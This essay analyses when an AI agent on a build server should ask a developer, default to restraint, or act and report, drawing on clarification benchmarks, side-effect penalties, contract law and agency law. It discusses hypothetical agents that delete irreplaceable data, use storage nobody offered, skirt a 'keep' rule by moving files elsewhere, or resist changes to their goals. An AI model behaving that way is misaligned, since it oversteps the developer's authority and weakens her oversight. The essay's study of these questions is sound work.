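| 0.20 | 80 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 0.98 | 2 | 9.8 | 3 |

Deleting the folder is better than asking only when p is above 0.97, and leaving it alone is better than asking only when p is below 0.3. Between those values the agent should ask, even though it can already guess her answer for much of that range. At p = 0.8, acting on the likelier answer would mean deleting the folder, with an expected loss nearly seven times that of asking.

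Suppose the developer is asleep and waking her carries a loss of 9. At p = 0.8, leaving the folder alone is best, with an expected loss of 8. Asking is best only if p is between 0.90 and about 0.91. If the loss from asking were above about 9.1, asking would never be best, because the better of the other two options never has an expected loss higher than that. A higher loss from asking can also make the agent less cautious. At p = 0.95, it would ask her during the day but delete the folder at night. The result depends heavily on how bad an interruption really is, and on the assumption that she would stand by her answer.

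In these sums, a question is useful only for the information it provides. One way to include her authority over the decision is to add a penalty, say 5, whenever the agent deletes without asking, even if she would have agreed. The expected loss from deleting is then 100(1 − p) + 5, which is never below 5, so during the day asking is better than deleting even if the agent is certain of her answer. At night, when asking adds a loss of 9, deleting is better once p is above 0.96.

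Someone might object that authority shouldn't be weighed against a night's sleep, and that an agent without permission doesn't gain it when asking becomes inconvenient. That seems right for serious matters, such as wiping the team's only backup. For a folder of videos, weighing the lack of permission against the inconvenience of asking seems closer to how colleagues treat one another.

### When the chance is a range

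If the developer has a settled view, p measures only the agent's uncertainty about it, so more evidence should push p towards 0 or 1. Horvitz's model fits this case because it assumes that the user either has the goal or doesn't. The assumption did little harm in LookOut, since people reading an email generally know whether they want their calendar. A user who didn't want it could also close it.

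If she has no view, her answer may depend on whether the agent calls the recordings a pile of videos or the only record of last month's failures. Say she is 80% likely to approve after the first description and 20% likely after the second. Nothing she has decided so far makes either description the right one for measuring p, so p is a range from 0.2 to 0.8. Learning more about her won't narrow it to a single number, because even if the agent knew everything about her, her answer could still depend on how it asks.

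Recent work on clarifying questions also tends to leave out the possibility that the requester doesn't yet want anything in particular. Suri, Mathur and colleagues, in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's predictions. The distinction is useful, but such a requester fits neither category well.

Averaging over the ways of putting the question would turn the range back into one number, perhaps 0.5, but the agent could control that number because the weights would describe how the agent is likely to ask. By planning to use the friendlier description, it could raise p to 0.8 without learning anything about her.

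The agent can still draw some conclusions from a range. Between 0.2 and 0.8, deleting has an expected loss of at least 20 and is always the worst option. Leaving the folder alone has an expected loss between 2 and 8, and asking has a loss of 3, so leaving is slightly better at one end of the range and asking is much better at the other. If asking has a loss of 9, leaving is best throughout the range.

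Asking has the advantage that its burden doesn't depend on p, so the agent can work out that burden without knowing what she would say. If wording can move p from 0.2 to 0.8, though, it can also change the answer she actually gives. The agent can reduce this problem by giving her both descriptions, but her answer still won't be a preference she already had. For an indeterminate request, asking can at most get a decision from the right person, so the case for it rests mainly on authority.

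### What agents gain by asking

Several research groups have measured how much questions help, mostly on programming tasks. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects. An agent has to change the code so that it passes tests for the requested fix. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reduce each report to a summary too vague to work from. They then compared how agents did with the full report, with only the summary, and with the summary plus the chance to question a simulated user, also GPT-4o.

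All six models tested did significantly better when they asked questions than with the summary alone, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, while the weakest model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 54%. All six still did significantly worse than with the full report. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

In that comparison, the agents were told that the user was holding back helpful details and that they should ask. Without such prompting, most of the models almost never asked. The result therefore measures how much agents gain from answers once they have been prompted to ask, not whether they notice on their own that something is missing.

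The agents also differed in how well they asked. The two Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about four questions and got nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that the user didn't know. Like the Claude Sonnet models, the agent on the build server should look first, and find out what the recordings are before it asks the developer what to do with them.

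In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) let the agent decide whether to ask. They also used a version of SWE-bench Verified with details missing, and tried dividing the work between one agent that edits the code and another that follows its progress and watches for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair resolved 69.4% of tasks, against 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask. According to an article about the study, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an agent that couldn't ask resolved 54.8%, and one with the full reports resolved 70.4%. So of the pair's 14.6-point gain over the agent that couldn't ask, 6.4 points came from the chance to ask and 8.2 from having a second agent watch for gaps.

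The pair asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, about three each time. On the other tasks it succeeded 76.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as the agent that couldn't ask, so it seems to have been right not to ask. The model Kimi K2.6 also resolved 69.4% of tasks in the same setup, but it asked on 87% of them, with nearly nine questions each time. Asking more questions evidently doesn't guarantee a higher success rate, and a person would have had to answer them all.

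*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests agents on three vaguer versions of each of 750 short programming problems. One version leaves out the goal, one leaves out necessary conditions, and one replaces a precise term with a loose one. For example, "Find the shortest palindrome that starts with the given string" becomes a request for a function that "finds a palindrome using the given string". A simulated user answers the agent's questions from a script. GPT-5-Coder did best of the eleven agents, recovering 95% of the missing conditions in an average of about one and a half rounds of questions. CodeLlama-70B recovered 39%.

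In ClarEval's best-known result, GPT-4o solved 89.0% of the problems when it had the missing details and 8.9% when it didn't. But the researchers supplied those details themselves, so the 89.0% measures how well a model does with perfect answers, not how well it does by asking. The 8.9% is partly a result of the design. For instance, the instructions for removing a problem's goal required that nobody could write the code correctly without asking. A low score confirms that the removal worked, but it is weak evidence of how often guessing fails in ordinary use.

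*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a benchmark where agents with full information solve 80–90% of tasks within three attempts. When agents have partial information and a tool for asking a human, the best solve about 30%.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested Edwards and Schuster's method with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a benchmark that lists the questions an agent ought to ask. On average the method asked only 24% of them. Fang and colleagues' own method asked 38%, and a larger share of its questions were on the list. For each possible question, their method generates two plausible answers, writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two sets of programs give different results. This is a good test for any question meant to gather information,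 because the agent doesn't need the answer if it would act the same way in either case.

### Answers that existed beforehand

These experiments test how agents handle missing information, which is an important limit on what they show about indeterminate requests. In both Ambig-SWE and ClarEval, the researchers took a complete request and moved part of it from the agent's instructions to a simulated user, so an agent that asks is recovering information that someone already has. The simulated user in Ambig-SWE has the full report, the developers' discussion of it and the names of the files that need changing. In ClarEval, the script contains the details that the researchers removed from the original problem.

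*Ask or Assume?* starts from SWE-bench Verified, the same collection of reports as Ambig-SWE. An agent succeeds by producing the fix that the original report called for, so there is a right answer before the agent asks anything. Human reviewers removed unclear reports when they compiled the collection, and some of those may have been unclear because their writers hadn't decided what they wanted.

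Vijayvargiya and colleagues explain that they didn't use reports that were vague to begin with because those have no verified complete version. Without one, they couldn't have told whether an agent did better because it had filled a real gap or for some other reason. Their choice is sensible for a controlled experiment, but it leaves out the requests most likely to be indeterminate.

If an agent asks about something the original report doesn't cover, the simulated user in Ambig-SWE replies that it doesn't have that information. The one in ClarEval says it has no specific requirements and tells the agent to follow standard practice. A real developer might give either reply, but she might also think it over, ask what the choices are, and form a view she didn't have before, which neither simulated user can do.

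To check that its vague requests were realistic, ClarEval had two experts rate 50 of them, and they scored about as natural as real questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help. But the ratings measure how the requests sound, and a request from someone who left out a detail can read exactly like one from someone who never considered it.

The scoring can also penalize an agent for finding a real gap. In the benchmark that Fang and colleagues used, a question counts as correct only if it matches one on the list, so a question about a choice nobody had thought of counts as unnecessary. Their method of comparing two plausible answers could detect such a choice, since it doesn't require knowing which answer is right, but it would get no credit for doing so.

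Some training methods make the same assumption. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask questions in simulated customer service tasks, each with a written statement of the customer's true goal. The model's reward for a question is how much the answer raises the probability it assigns to that statement, and the reward is zero if it doesn't ask. This encourages specific questions, and it improved success rates by 3.7% on average across five agents. But because the goal is fixed before the conversation begins, a model trained only in this way has no incentive to ask questions that lead a customer to decide something new.

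The benchmarks are therefore good evidence for asking when the developer already has a reason to keep the recordings or to let them go. They are much weaker evidence for asking when she has never heard of the recordings. To test that case, researchers would need to give real people a choice that is new to them and has no correct answer to check against. The researchers could have the agent consult some of these people and choose for the others. A few days later, they could ask everyone whether they stood by the result, and ask those the agent hadn't consulted whether they minded.

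## The case for a conservative default

If the developer is asleep, the agent would have to wake her to ask, and guessing is risky. A conservative default avoids both problems by committing the agent in advance to the more restrained course. In the simplest version, the agent leaves the recordings alone, the release fails, and the developer finds out in the morning.

The best argument for a conservative default is that she can know about it beforehand. If her agent never deletes anything she hasn't clearly handed over, she doesn't have to predict how it would weigh a release against a folder of videos. Before going to bed, she can widen its permissions, clear more space herself or leave her phone on. An agent that decides case by case may choose better on average, but it is harder to plan around.

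Timing also favours restraint. If the agent holds back tonight, the release will be late, but she can still tell it to go ahead tomorrow, whereas deleted recordings cannot be recovered. She will probably also choose better tomorrow, because by then she will know that the recordings exist and can watch a few.

A fixed rule also leaves the agent less room to talk itself into believing it has permission. Nobody can make the recordings again, whether the agent describes them as clutter or as evidence.

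People use "conservative" for at least four rules, but the argument so far assumes that everyone agrees on which course is the conservative one.

### Four rules called conservative

- **Read the grant of authority narrowly.** The agent does only what the request or a standing rule clearly permits.
- **Prefer the reversible act.** If several acts would do the job, the agent picks one that the requester can undo.
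- **Change as little as possible.** The agent picks the act with the smallest effect that still does the job.
- **Do nothing.** The agent stops and leaves everything as it is.

On the build server, these rules can recommend four different acts. Suppose the agent finds three more ways to make room. It could delete thousands of intermediate files from last year. These are plainly "old build files" under the team's rule, but nobody could recreate them exactly because the team has since changed its tools. It could move the recordings to the team's online storage, which nobody has told it to use. Or it could delete only the longest recording, which would free just enough space.

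| Rule | What the agent does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow authority | Deletes last year's intermediate files | Thousands of files are gone for good |
| Reversible act | Moves the recordings to online storage | Nobody offered it that storage |
| Smallest change | Deletes the longest recording | It had no clear permission, and the file is gone for good |
| Do nothing | Leaves the disk as it is | The release fails |

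The agent that reads its authority narrowly destroys the most here, because the team's rule happens to allow a lot. An agent that had to follow both of the first two rules would do nothing, since none of the three ways of making room is both clearly permitted and reversible. So a company that tells its agent only to "be conservative" has given it little guidance.

The arguments for restraint don't all support the same rule either. The argument from predictability supports doing nothing or reading authority narrowly, because the developer can then check the agent's conduct against her own words. The argument from timing supports taking the reversible action, which keeps her choice open and may also save the release.

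### How contract law fills gaps

When two businesses disagree about something their contract doesn't mention, a court can apply a default rule, meaning a term that holds unless the parties agreed otherwise. The court needs a reason to choose one term over another. Stone (2026), in *Democratic Defaults*, cites the legal scholar Richard Craswell's argument that theories which base contract law on the morality of promising give no guidance on how to fill gaps. Similarly, the agent's duty to do what the developer asked doesn't seem to determine what it should do about something she neither asked for nor ruled out.

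One common approach is to choose the term that most parties would have wanted, which lawyers call a majoritarian default. It saves most people from having to write the term down, and the rest can opt out. This approach suits indeterminate requests because it doesn't depend on what this particular developer thinks. The agent's makers could ask a few hundred developers what they would want and build in the most popular answer.

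A majoritarian default, however, would be conservative about some kinds of act and quite free about others. Most developers would presumably want an agent to clear a download cache without fuss, but to keep test recordings that nobody can make again.

Some contract gaps have no best term. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, notes that many common gaps, such as a missing price, concern only how to divide the gains. A higher price is better for the seller and worse for the buyer, so no single price is the most efficient. To copy the bargain they would have struck, a court would have to consider which of them had more bargaining power. A request from one person rarely raises this problem, but one that affects a shared server can. If one colleague wants the disk space and another wants the recordings, asking what most developers would choose may not settle who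 should give way.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner defended a very different kind of default in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). In American sales law, a court can supply a reasonable price if the contract leaves it out, but it generally won't enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity, so the default quantity is in effect zero. Hardly anyone signs a contract to buy nothing, so most parties would not have chosen this term. Ayres and Gertner call it a penalty default because it gives the parties a reason to state the quantity themselves, which they can do far more easily than a court can work it out afterwards.

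A penalty default can also push one side to share what it knows. In *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854, a mill stood idle because carriers were late in delivering its broken crankshaft to the engineers who were to make a new one. The mill's owners sued for their lost profits. The court rejected the claim, holding that the carriers had no reason to know the mill couldn't run without the shaft. On Ayres and Gertner's reading, the rule gives a customer with unusually high stakes a reason to say so, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

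A failed release could work in the same way. If a release fails because the agent wouldn't touch a folder, the developer will probably say more next time. This makes sense when she has a settled view and didn't mention it, because she is then better informed than the agent. If the recordings are new to her, the agent is better informed, because it has just looked at the disk. A penalty default should then push the agent to speak, perhaps by denying it permission to touch anything it hasn't told her about. The mill's owners would respond to such a rule because they want their money, but an agent will respond only if its makers have trained or programmed it to.

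The theory is least helpful when the developer has no view, because a penalty can't make her disclose a view she doesn't have. Losing the release may prompt her to form one, but that is a harsh penalty for not having answered a question she couldn't have foreseen.

### Contracts and reward functions

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this theory to AI. They compared a contract with a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour and so determines what it learns to do. Nobody can write a complete contract, which would cover every action in every possible state of the world. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Reward functions are also incomplete, because their designers can't think of everything, sometimes choose not to spend the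 effort, and sometimes want something that no known method can teach. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that wrongly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Some contracts are incomplete on purpose, because the parties expect to renegotiate once they know more. The risk is that one side will then demand payment for agreeing to a change. This comparison helps the case for starting narrow, because an ordinary software agent requires no payment when its instructions change, and the developer can widen its scope with a sentence. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider more strategic systems that might resist changes to their goals, and correcting those later would be less certain.

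They also draw on economists' work about who should decide when a contract doesn't cover a situation. One model distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the capacity to get one's choice carried out. In the middle of the night, the developer has formal authority over the recordings, but the agent has real authority because it knows they are there and can delete them. If the agent reads its permissions narrowly, it won't use its real authority where she hasn't given it formal authority.

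The paper's main example comes from earlier work on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later someone puts a vase in its path. If its designers rewarded it only for moving boxes, it will ignore the vase and knock it over. A human mover whose contract pays only for boxes will walk around the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that law and custom add implied terms to the mover's contract, so if she breaks the vase, she expects to pay for it, lose future work or at least feel ashamed. They conjecture that AI systems will also need to learn to predict what the people around them would count as wrongdoing. Their paper is theoretical, and they did not test such a system.

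This explains well why the agent shouldn't wipe a colleague's unfinished work. It is less useful for the recordings, since there is probably no custom about whether this developer should keep a month-old folder of test videos. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat learning a community's norms as a different project from learning one person's preferences. An indeterminate request can fall outside both, because there may be no relevant norm and the person may not have formed a preference yet.

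They also doubt that an instruction to minimize impact could replace such knowledge, because the right amount of caution can differ even when the room and the boxes look the same. Perhaps the mover has a deadline that she can meet only by knocking over the vase. Perhaps the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and nobody cares about the vase. Or perhaps the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery.

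The medical equipment example is also a good objection to restraint in general, because holding back can hurt people. If tonight's release fixes a fault that is locking customers out of their accounts, leaving the recordings alone keeps them locked out for another day. Other programs also keep writing to the disk while the agent waits, and once it is full they may crash or lose data.

A defender can reply that the developer can foresee these drawbacks and reduce them, for example by naming a colleague for the agent to call. The developer can also write an exception that lets the agent delete whatever it must if customers can't log in. But the agent then has to judge whether the situation is serious enough to use the exception, which makes its conduct less predictable. That seems worth accepting for a server that customers depend on, but the exception is hardly necessary for one that only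 runs nightly tests.

### Putting a number on side effects

Some researchers tried to express the idea of changing little in mathematical terms. They usually subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward for doing the task. It is hard to define a side effect without listing everything people care about.

In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure called relative reachability. It starts from a baseline, a state of the world to compare the present one with. For every possible state s, the method asks how easily the agent could bring s about from the baseline and from where it is now. Each answer is a number between 0, for impossible, and 1, for a state it is already in. The penalty is the average over all s of

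max(0, reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the present state).

The measure penalizes the agent only for making states harder or impossible to reach. If the agent deletes the recordings, it can never again reach a state in which they exist, so the penalty is large. If it moves them to other storage, it can still reach those states with a little more work, so the penalty is small. The measure therefore comes closer to favoring reversible acts than to counting changes.

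*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), by Alexander Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, presents a method that uses goals instead of states. In attainable utility preservation, the agent has a set of extra goals besides its real task. Before each action, it compares how well it could achieve each extra goal after that action with how well it could after doing nothing. It loses reward for a difference in either direction, so it has a reason to avoid gaining power as well as losing options. In small simulated worlds, the method reduced side effects even with randomly generated extra goals.

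Random goals contain no information about what anyone wants, yet an agent that preserved its ability to pursue them also tended to preserve things people cared about. When a request is indeterminate, an agent could keep the developer's options open in the same way without knowing which she would choose. One weakness is that the method measures what the agent could still do, which isn't always what the developer could still do. For example, she would lose access to the recordings if the agent moved them to an account that only it can open, even though its own options would be preserved.

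Both methods also depend on the baseline, as Krakovna and colleagues showed with a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer who will eat it. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the sushi away, because eating it is an irreversible change. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, this problem disappears, but another can arise. In a second version, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. It then has a reason to put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

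The same choice arises on the build server. Suppose a program is scheduled to run at midnight and delete all recordings older than 90 days. An agent would have to stop the program if it wanted to keep the disk as it found it, but would let it run if it wanted to leave the disk as it would have been had nobody given it a task. Either way, the agent could say it was changing as little as possible.

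A third baseline avoids both problems in the restaurant by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But it can remove the agent's reason to undo its own side effects. If the agent switches off a backup program to save space, it is penalized once. After that, "doing nothing" means leaving the backups off, so the agent can do so without further penalty.

The objection that "conservative" has no meaning without a baseline is correct, but the defender replies that a default needs only a baseline the developer knows, not the one true baseline. "Leave the server as it would have been without you, except for the release" is a usable instruction, even if it sometimes gives a poor result. Somebody still has to choose the baseline, and that choice determines whether the midnight program runs.

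Later work made the penalties more practical, but designers still had to choose a baseline. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied attainable utility preservation to larger simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules. With just one randomly generated extra goal, the agent avoided many side effects and still completed its task. A 2021 review by David Lindner and colleagues, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, still listed the choice of baseline among the main design problems, along with how to measure departures from it and how heavily to penalize them.

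These experiments used small worlds with explicit reward functions. A working server has far too many possible states to check one by one, and people give today's agents tasks in ordinary language. Companies now often call for restraint in the documents that describe how their models should behave.

### Failing the task

Microsoft published such a document in September 2026, a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft aims to keep humans in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must fail a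 task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to revise it before using it to guide model development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how models trained on it behave.

The principle is easy to apply when a rule is clear. Suppose the team has forbidden the agent to delete anything in the folder named "keep". The agent could move the recordings to another folder and delete them there, which would follow the rule's wording but defeat its purpose. Under Microsoft's principle, it should let the release fail. This is sensible partly because a capable agent that is allowed to look for ways around its rules will usually find one.

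The principle is harder to apply when nobody knows whether the rule covers the case. An agent that counts the recordings as "old build files" and deletes them isn't obviously working around a limit, because it may have read the rule correctly. The principle protects limits that somebody has already set, and the recordings are difficult mostly because nobody has set one. To require restraint here, Microsoft would also need a rule about doubtful readings, such as the narrow reading of authority.

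### When every course breaks something

Conflicting cues cause a further problem because even doing nothing may break a rule. If the team expects the agent to enforce its 90-day rule, deleting the four-month-old recordings in the "keep" folder goes against the label, but leaving them breaks the rule, even if the agent gives up on the release. Reading its authority narrowly doesn't help much either, because the rule requires the agent to delete old recordings as well as permitting it.

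The best reply is that some breaches are easier to repair than others. The developer can still delete the files tomorrow if the agent keeps them tonight, but she can't restore them if the agent deletes them. By preferring the reversible act, the agent can therefore decide what to do where the other rules don't settle it, without working out which cue the developer would have followed.

The reply works only if waiting is reversible. Suppose the online storage is full, the recordings are the only thing left to delete, and a customer will cancel a contract unless the release goes out by midnight. The agent must lose either the contract or the recordings, and the developer can't recover either one. A default could still settle the choice in advance, for instance by always keeping data, and the developer would have had a chance to change it. But whoever writes that default would have to argue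 that data usually matters more than deadlines, because keeping the data would be no more conservative than meeting the deadline.

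## The case for acting and then reporting

The choices a request leaves open are rarely as stark as one between a customer's contract and the only copy of some data. The agent can usually do something useful tonight that the developer can undo tomorrow. On the build server, it can move the recordings to the team's online storage, let the release run, and leave her a message about what it did.

Many gaps in a request concern choices that are easy to reverse, such as where a file goes, what a new function is called or which of two layouts a draft uses. Asking about all of them would probably take more of the developer's time than correcting the few the agent got wrong.

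It is also easier to judge a finished result than to answer a hypothetical question. Someone who can't say what colour she wants a room may know at once that she dislikes the green on the wall. This matters most when a request is indeterminate. To answer a question at midnight, the user would have to imagine the recordings, the release and what she might need next month. In the morning, the release has run and there is a folder she can open. She may find that she doesn't care about the folder, in which case the question would have interrupted her for nothing.

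### What it needs to work

The developer herself has to be able to undo the act without more trouble or expense than she would accept, because the agent may have shut down by the time she objects. She also has to be able to reverse every effect she cares about. Moving the recordings back from online storage restores the folder, but if they show customers' account details and forty colleagues could open them there, she can't undo whatever those colleagues saw.

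The agent has to report both its choice and the alternatives, because she can't disagree with a choice she doesn't know it made. "Freed enough space, release completed" would be true, but it wouldn't lead her to ask about recordings. The agent should tell her that it moved a month of test recordings that nobody can make again, that it could have deleted them or let the release fail, and how to get them back.

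The report also has to reach her while she can still reverse the act. Some storage services delete files after a week. Reversal often gets harder before it becomes impossible, because other work comes to depend on the choice. Renaming a function takes a minute on the day the agent writes it, and perhaps a day once twenty other programs use it.

### Telling before and telling after

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described this way of working in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater machines. They set out ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The upper half of the scale differs mainly in what the computer tells the person, and when:

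| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 5 | Chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | Chooses an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and necessarily tells the person what it did |
| 8 | Does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Does the whole job and tells the person if it decides she should know |
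| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell her |

A permission prompt works at level 5. Acting and then reporting is level 7 only if the agent always reports. An agent that only records its choices in a log that the developer must think to open is at level 8. One that mentions only what it considers important is at level 9, and an agent that writes short summaries can easily end up there.

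Level 6 is a useful compromise. If the agent sees at 9 p.m. that the disk will fill up, it can tell the developer that it will move the recordings at midnight unless she objects. But this treats her silence as consent, so it protects her only if she is awake to read the message.

The scale doesn't recommend a level, and one agent can use several. It might clear temporary files at level 7 and ask for approval at level 5 before it deletes anything nobody can recreate.

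Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, takes a similar position. It says that stopping to wait for a person can take a lot of time on long autonomous tasks, and that Claude should look for reasonable ways to avoid this, such as finding a way to put a question to someone or making its choices clear and reversible. Claude should keep working productively in the meantime. The constitution also calls for special caution about potentially destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when nobody is watching, and says that pausing is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action.

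In the build server case, that guidance favours moving the recordings and sending the developer a question at the same time, and it counts against deleting them. It doesn't specify how sure the agent should be that she will see the message.

### How the law treats a reasonable reading

Courts have long dealt with people who acted first on unclear instructions and told their employers afterwards. In the law of agency, the principal gives the instructions and the agent acts on the principal's behalf. Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, notes that a computer program can't legally be an agent, so the cases don't govern the build server, but they are still a good record of what people have considered reasonable.

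In the leading English case, *Ireland v. Livingston* (1872), Livingston, an English merchant, ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius, adding that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. They could get only about 400 tons at his price, and shipped that. Livingston refused the sugar because he had meant a single cargo of roughly 500 tons. The House of Lords decided for the agents, who had read the letter as letting them send what they could get. As *Kinnear v. Powell* later summarized the rule, if the wording is ambiguous and an agent "bona fide adopts a permissible construction", the principal can't disown the act because he meant something else.

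Livingston knew what he wanted, so his was a case of missing information. American law also covers steps that the principal never considered. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of that law. Its section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), lets an agent do what is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. For example, someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline. Kleinberger quotes the reason given in an earlier edition of the Restatement, that the principal usually "does not think of, far less specifically direct" all the steps involved.

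So the law doesn't forbid a step just because the person making the request didn't consider it, which supports acting. If the team already keeps old files in its online storage, moving the recordings there looks incidental to freeing space. Opening a new paid account in the developer's name would be much harder to defend.

The agent's reading must also serve the principal. Kleinberger quotes a comment in the Restatement that an agent is not free to "exploit gaps or arguable ambiguities" for its own benefit or someone else's when that doesn't serve the principal's known purposes. A software agent earns no commission, but if its makers trained it by rewarding finished tasks, it may lean towards readings that let it finish.

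The Court of Appeal added a qualification in *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983). Indian buyers of cloves learned that the ship and cargo were lost, and obtained an Indian court order to stop their bank from paying under a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay once it receives certain documents. Another bank sued for the money in England, relying partly on its own reading of the credit. Lord Justice Robert Goff said that anyone who relies on their own reading must have acted reasonably in all the circumstances. He added that if the ambiguity is plain on the face of the document and there is time to ask, it may well be right to get the instructions clarified first, especially with modern communications.

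Kleinberger gives a more everyday example. Bernice asks Joe to order a round of drinks and charge it to her, because it's Happy Hour. At the bar, Joe finds that Happy Hour has ended and the drinks are full price. Charging her anyway would be unreasonable, since she gave the discount as her reason. He calls across to tell her, and she signals him to go ahead, which gives him new authority to charge her.

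The 90-day rule and the folder named "keep" create a plain ambiguity of this kind. If the developer is at her desk, the agent can hardly excuse its choice by saying that it picked one of two reasonable readings, since a short message would have settled the question. That excuse is better at night, when a message would still arrive instantly but wouldn't wake her.

This latitude doesn't extend to clear conditions. In the High Court case *Swotbooks.com Ltd v Royal Bank of Scotland Plc* (2011), a bank paid £231,021.49 to a German book wholesaler under a letter of credit that required a transport document. The bookseller that arranged the credit owed the wholesaler at least that much. But the judge held that a courier's letter, written more than a year after the deliveries and giving no dates or destinations, was not a transport document. He quoted a 1926 judgment that a bank that departs from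 its conditions "acts at its own risk". An agent that breaks a clear rule to help the developer isn't filling a gap in its instructions, even if it reports the breach promptly.

Sometimes the instruction to consult is itself unclear. In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Company v. Spicer* (1906), a New York paper maker had told its Sydney agents that all contracts must "be submitted for approval". Chief Justice Griffith thought this could mean that the agents had authority only to pass on offers, which is asking, or that they could make provisional contracts that stood unless New York objected, which is acting and then reporting. The buyers' lawyers argued that nobody who wanted paper could be expected to wait months for an answer from New York. The court ordered a new trial because a jury could reasonably accept the second meaning. A team that tells its agent to "run deletions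 past us" leaves much the same ambiguity.

The cases are about who bears the loss when an agent's reading of a request turns out to be wrong, not whether the agent should have taken the risk. Kleinberger recalls that Henry II of England cried out for someone to rid him of a troublesome cleric, and four barons killed the Archbishop of Canterbury. On Kleinberger's analysis, the barons acted as the king's agents because they had reasonably interpreted his words, whatever he privately meant. That makes Henry answerable for the killing, but the killing can't be undone. To justify acting, an agent therefore needs both a reasonable reading of the request and an action that can be undone.

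### When nobody can reach the principal

The law also has a doctrine for emergencies, agency of necessity, which validates otherwise unauthorized acts. It operates "without the knowledge or will of the principal", according to *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*. Courts have generally applied it only when the agent couldn't practically get instructions, the act was reasonably necessary to protect the principal's interests, and the agent acted in good faith.

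A borderline case under the doctrine is a better guide to the recordings. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *China Pacific S.A. v. Food Corporation of India (The Winson)* (1981) reports that a ship carrying wheat to Bombay ran onto a reef in the South China Sea in 1975. Salvors rescued 15,429 tons of the wheat, took it to Manila and stored it there at their own expense. The House of Lords held that the wheat's owners had to repay them.

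The salvors could reach the owners, who knew that the wheat needed shelter but gave no instructions about it. Lord Diplock based the salvors' right to repayment on their duty to look after goods in their care. He wanted to keep the term "agency of necessity" for cases about whether someone could commit the principal to a contract with a third party.

The salvors did what the advocate of acting and reporting recommends when they kept the wheat usable and left its owners free to decide what to do with it. Moving the recordings to storage is similar. Deleting them would be like throwing the wheat overboard to refloat the ship, which a captain is justified in doing only in an emergency.

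A late release usually isn't an emergency. The developer is also asleep, but a phone call would wake her. If the release would let locked-out customers back into their accounts, the agent should probably call her, and act on its own only if she doesn't answer. If the release is routine, necessity gives the agent no extra authority, and the case for moving the recordings depends on how easily she can reverse the move.

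### What a missed report does to the sums

The build server example, with its invented numbers, can also include this option. Suppose the online storage deletes anything left there for a week, so moving the recordings there means they will be deleted a week later unless someone brings them back. As before, p is the chance that the developer would approve of losing them. Moving them has a loss of 1, and bringing them back has a loss of 5. If she would have wanted them back but misses the report, the loss is 100.

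Let m be the chance that she misses the report. If she wants the recordings back, the loss averages 5(1 − m) + 100m, or 5 + 95m. The expected loss from acting and then reporting is therefore

1 + (1 − p)(5 + 95m).

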